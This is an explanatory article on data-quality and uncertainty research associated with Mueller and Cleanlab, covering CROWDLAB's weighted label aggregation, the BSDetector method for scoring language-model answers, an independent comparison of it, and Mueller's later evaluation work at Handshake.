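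Confident learning starts from one label per example, but companies often pay several people to label the same data and must choose one answer when the labels differ. The usual solution is a majority vote, which gives careful and careless annotators equal weight and can't help with an example that only one person labelled. In *CROWDLAB*, Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) added a classifier's prediction to the vote and weighted the classifier and each annotator by estimated reliability.

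The user first trains any classifier on the majority-vote labels and collects its predictions for held-out examples. CROWDLAB then turns each annotator's label into probabilities and averages them with the classifier's. Suppose there are ten classes, and annotators match the majority 91% of the time on examples with more than one label. A "cat" label then becomes a probability of 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes.

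Each annotator's weight is

w = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − b)

where *s* is how often the annotator agrees with other people who labelled the same examples, and *b* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. With ten equally common classes, *b* is 0.1. An annotator who agrees with the others 91% of the time gets a weight of 0.9, and one who agrees 55% of the time gets 0.5. Someone who does no better than the constant guess gets zero.

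CROWDLAB uses the same formula for the classifier's weight, where *s* is the classifier's agreement with the majority vote. It then multiplies the result by the square root of the average number of labels per example. A classifier that matches the majority 82% of the time starts with a weight of 0.8, which rises to 1.2 if examples have 2.25 labels on average.

Now suppose this classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat", but the annotators choose "cat":

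| Who labelled the picture "cat" | Combined "cat" | Combined "dog" | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker annotator (weight 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.64 | dog |
| The stronger annotator (weight 0.9) | 0.42 | 0.52 | dog |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.42 | cat |

In the top row, for example, the "cat" figure is (1.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.91) / (1.2 + 0.5) = 0.30. The classifier outweighs either annotator alone but not the two together. The highest probability also serves as a quality score, and all three scores here are low enough to justify asking another annotator.

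CROWDLAB also rates the annotators. It combines how often a person agrees with the chosen labels and the average probability it assigns to that person's labels. Someone whose mistakes are plausible therefore gets a higher rating than someone who makes just as many absurd ones.

The design draws on Mueller's earlier work on combining models, including AutoGluon, which Goh and colleagues used to train their classifiers. For the averaging step, they cite a 2021 paper that Mueller co-wrote.

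They tested CROWDLAB on CIFAR-10H, which contains about 50 new human labels for each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, and treated the original CIFAR-10 labels as the truth. The full set was unrealistically easy, because the annotators rarely disagreed and few companies can pay for 50 labels per picture. For the main test, the researchers therefore started with the 25 least accurate annotators and added others from worst to best.

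Each method scored the majority-vote labels, about 4% of which were wrong. The researchers then checked how many errors were among the lowest scores. They report ratios to a random sample, which convert to these counts for ResNet-18, the weaker of their two classifiers:

| Method | Errors in the lowest 10 | In the lowest 100 | In the lowest 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 2 | 26 | 97 |
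| Classifier's probability for the label | 8 | 79 | 210 |
| CROWDLAB | 10 | 73 | 243 |

A random sample of 500 would contain about 21 errors. CROWDLAB did best overall, though the classifier alone found more errors in the lowest 100. With a stronger classifier, the gap in the lowest 500 narrowed to 275 errors for CROWDLAB and 255 for the classifier alone, so the annotators' individual labels added less.

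CROWDLAB also beat Dawid–Skene, a widely used statistical method from 1979, at every cut-off. Dawid–Skene estimates how often each annotator mistakes one class for another. With ten classes, that takes 100 figures per annotator, which are hard to estimate for someone who has labelled only a few pictures. CROWDLAB estimates one figure per annotator and one shared by all of them.

All the tests of CROWDLAB used versions of one image dataset, so the evidence doesn't cover the full range of the method's claimed uses. CROWDLAB also needs a good classifier, and Goh and colleagues warn that an overconfident one can make the quality scores too optimistic.

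### Scoring a language model's answers

CROWDLAB and confident learning need a model's probabilities for a fixed list of classes. A language model writes free text, and companies that sell access to one often don't reveal its probabilities. Chen and Mueller (2023) got around this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* by questioning the model repeatedly. They named the method BSDetector, with "BS" short for "bad and speculative". Chen was affiliated with both Cleanlab and the University of Maryland.

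BSDetector first gets an ordinary answer with the model's temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. It then asks the same question five more times at a temperature of 1.0, telling the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. If the model is unsure, these answers should vary.

A smaller language model compares each new answer with the original and estimates the probability that the two contradict each other. The similarity *s* is one minus that probability. This allows for differences in wording, but the smaller model can be unreliable on one-word answers, so BSDetector also computes a match score *r*, which is 1 if the answers are identical and 0 if they aren't. The agreement for each new answer is 0.8*s* + 0.2*r*, and the observed consistency, *O*, is the average over the five.

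A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, which resampling would miss. BSDetector therefore shows the model its original answer and asks whether it is correct, incorrect or uncertain, then asks again whether the model is really sure. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and the average is the self-reflection score, *S*. Chen and Mueller had tried asking for a confidence from 0 to 100, but the models tended to give figures above 90 regardless.

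The final score is

C = 0.7*O* + 0.3*S*

Take an invented case in which a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Of its five further answers, two are "Sydney" and three are "Canberra". Suppose the similarity to the original answer is 1 for "Sydney" and 0.1 for "Canberra":

- Agreement for each "Sydney": 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1
- Agreement for each "Canberra": 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08
- Observed consistency: (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.08) / 5 = 0.448
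- Self-reflection, if the model answers "correct" and then "not sure": (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75
- Final score: 0.7 × 0.448 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.54

A company could send answers with scores this low to a person or to another model, or have the system reply "I don't know".

If all five further answers had been "Sydney", the score would have been at least 0.70, even if the model had twice judged its answer incorrect, so the self-check can only partly make up for consistent mistakes. Chen and Mueller write that the 0.7 should be larger for people who put more trust in the model's self-assessment, but this seems to be a slip, since a larger value gives self-assessment less weight in their formula.

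They tested two OpenAI models on four sets of questions. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Benchmark | Resampling alone | Self-check alone | BSDetector | Accuracy, ordinary answer | Accuracy, best-scoring of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 | 47.5% | 69.4% |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 75.3% | 82.0% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 72.7% | 73.2% |
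| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 | 73.5% | 76.0% |

The three columns of decimals show the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. BSDetector was clearly ahead on all four benchmarks. "Resampling alone" was a simpler version of its consistency check, without the step-by-step instruction or the exact-match test. Without the instruction, BSDetector's own figure on GSM8K fell from 0.951 to 0.837.

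The two accuracy columns show another use of BSDetector, in which the model writes five candidate answers and BSDetector picks the one with the highest score. Much of the large gain on GSM8K may have come from extra reasoning, because the ordinary answers were written without the step-by-step instruction, while BSDetector compared the candidates with answers written with it. A majority vote among the step-by-step answers would have been a harder baseline to beat than a single ordinary answer.

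These checks make answers slower and more expensive. Scoring one answer takes seven extra calls to the model, five for new answers and two for the self-check. Choosing among five candidates takes ten times the computation of an ordinary answer, but Chen and Mueller thought this worthwhile for high-stakes uses. Increasing the number of samples from five to ten made little difference on three of the four benchmarks.

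They also applied BSDetector to automatic marking. GPT-4 marked another model's TriviaQA answers as right or wrong, and was correct 83.7% of the time. The results were more reliable when people re-marked the answers whose verdicts BSDetector scored lowest than when they re-marked a random selection.

### TLM and the independent evidence

Cleanlab introduced TLM two months after the BSDetector paper appeared. BSDetector was probably TLM's starting point, since both score a language model's answers and Mueller presented both as ways to get more accurate answers. But Chen and Mueller don't mention TLM, and the company may have changed the scoring since, so their results can't be taken as measurements of TLM.

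Mueller told Cerebral Valley that TLM could produce answers 10% more accurate than GPT-4's, but he didn't describe the test. He also said that Cleanlab's data platform used TLM internally to check customers' text. The company therefore used TLM's scores in its older business of cleaning datasets as well as for checking answers.

An independent comparison of the published method, BSDetector, was less favourable. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 ways of scoring answers that models gave without step-by-step reasoning, using four small open models and three benchmarks. BSDetector ranked in the third tier by average results on seven measures. The top two methods, Deg and EigV, also sample several answers but don't ask the model to judge itself.

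The results varied widely even for one model. On Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, BSDetector had a 0.72 probability of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one on TriviaQA, the highest of the 16 methods. On GSM8K the probability was 0.35, the lowest of the 16 and worse than chance. Chen and Mueller had measured 0.95 on GSM8K with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 0.35 is weak evidence by itself because Qwen3-1.7B got nearly every GSM8K problem wrong, which left few correct answers to compare.

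The ranking may also understate how well BSDetector works with today's best models, because the largest of the four models tested had only about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ou and colleagues found that BSDetector did 6.6% better on the larger model in each family than on the smaller one, and they suggest that self-checking depends on how well a model can assess its own answers. Even so, the study gives buyers reason to test TLM against simpler methods on their own data.

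### Mueller's case for improving data

Mueller criticized other data-quality tools because most require users to write rules, for example that a price must be above zero. He told Cerebral Valley that rules work only for tables and only for problems that someone has thought of, and that "you're not going to anticipate all the possible problems in the dataset". He wanted models to learn from the data and find the problems themselves. He said other companies treated the path from data to AI as a "one-way street", while Cleanlab's scientists worked on the path from AI back to data.

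He still expected people to be involved, because the software can't determine where a company's data came from or how the company will use it. "The overarching data-improvement problem will always be a human-in-the-loop workflow", he said. CROWDLAB and BSDetector fit this view, since both can rank cases for someone to check.

Mueller also said that "your company's data is your competitive advantage", arguing that a company still benefits from cleaned data after it replaces its model with a better one.

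He thought the same argument applied to language models. Companies often trained a model further on their customer-service chats and got worse results than GPT-4 could give with good instructions. He blamed the irrelevant exchanges and bad information in the chats. Mueller said several companies had cleaned their data with Cleanlab, repeated the training with the same settings and got error rates 50% below GPT-4's. He also said few big companies were using systems that answer employees' questions from company documents, because the documents were messy, duplicated or out of date.

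Mueller had an obvious stake in this argument, and he named no companies or tests to support the figures. He also said that cleaning data often improved accuracy by 15–50%. Cleanlab's magazine-review test fits that range only if he meant a reduction in errors.

### Research at Handshake

Since the sale, Mueller has given his title as director of AI research at Handshake, where he leads research on "Data and Evaluations for frontier AI". He had already worked on evaluations, which are tests of what models can do, in the 2021 test-set study.

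A Handshake job advertisement for research in this area gives some idea of the work. Researchers publish papers, release open-source software and build public benchmarks with experts from the company's network. They also work with the leading AI laboratories and can learn what those laboratories need.

The newest selected publication on Mueller's page is still his 2024 paper with Chen, which appeared at ACL, a major conference on language technology. Cleanlab's former staff have been active at Handshake, which in May 2026 announced Gandalf, an AI agent that grades other agents' work by inspecting the files and tools they used. On Handshake's own banking benchmark, the cheapest version of Gandalf beat the next-best grader at about a tenth of the cost. Athalye explained that earlier graders lost information because they gave a language model a written record of the work. It is unclear whether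 Mueller worked on Gandalf.
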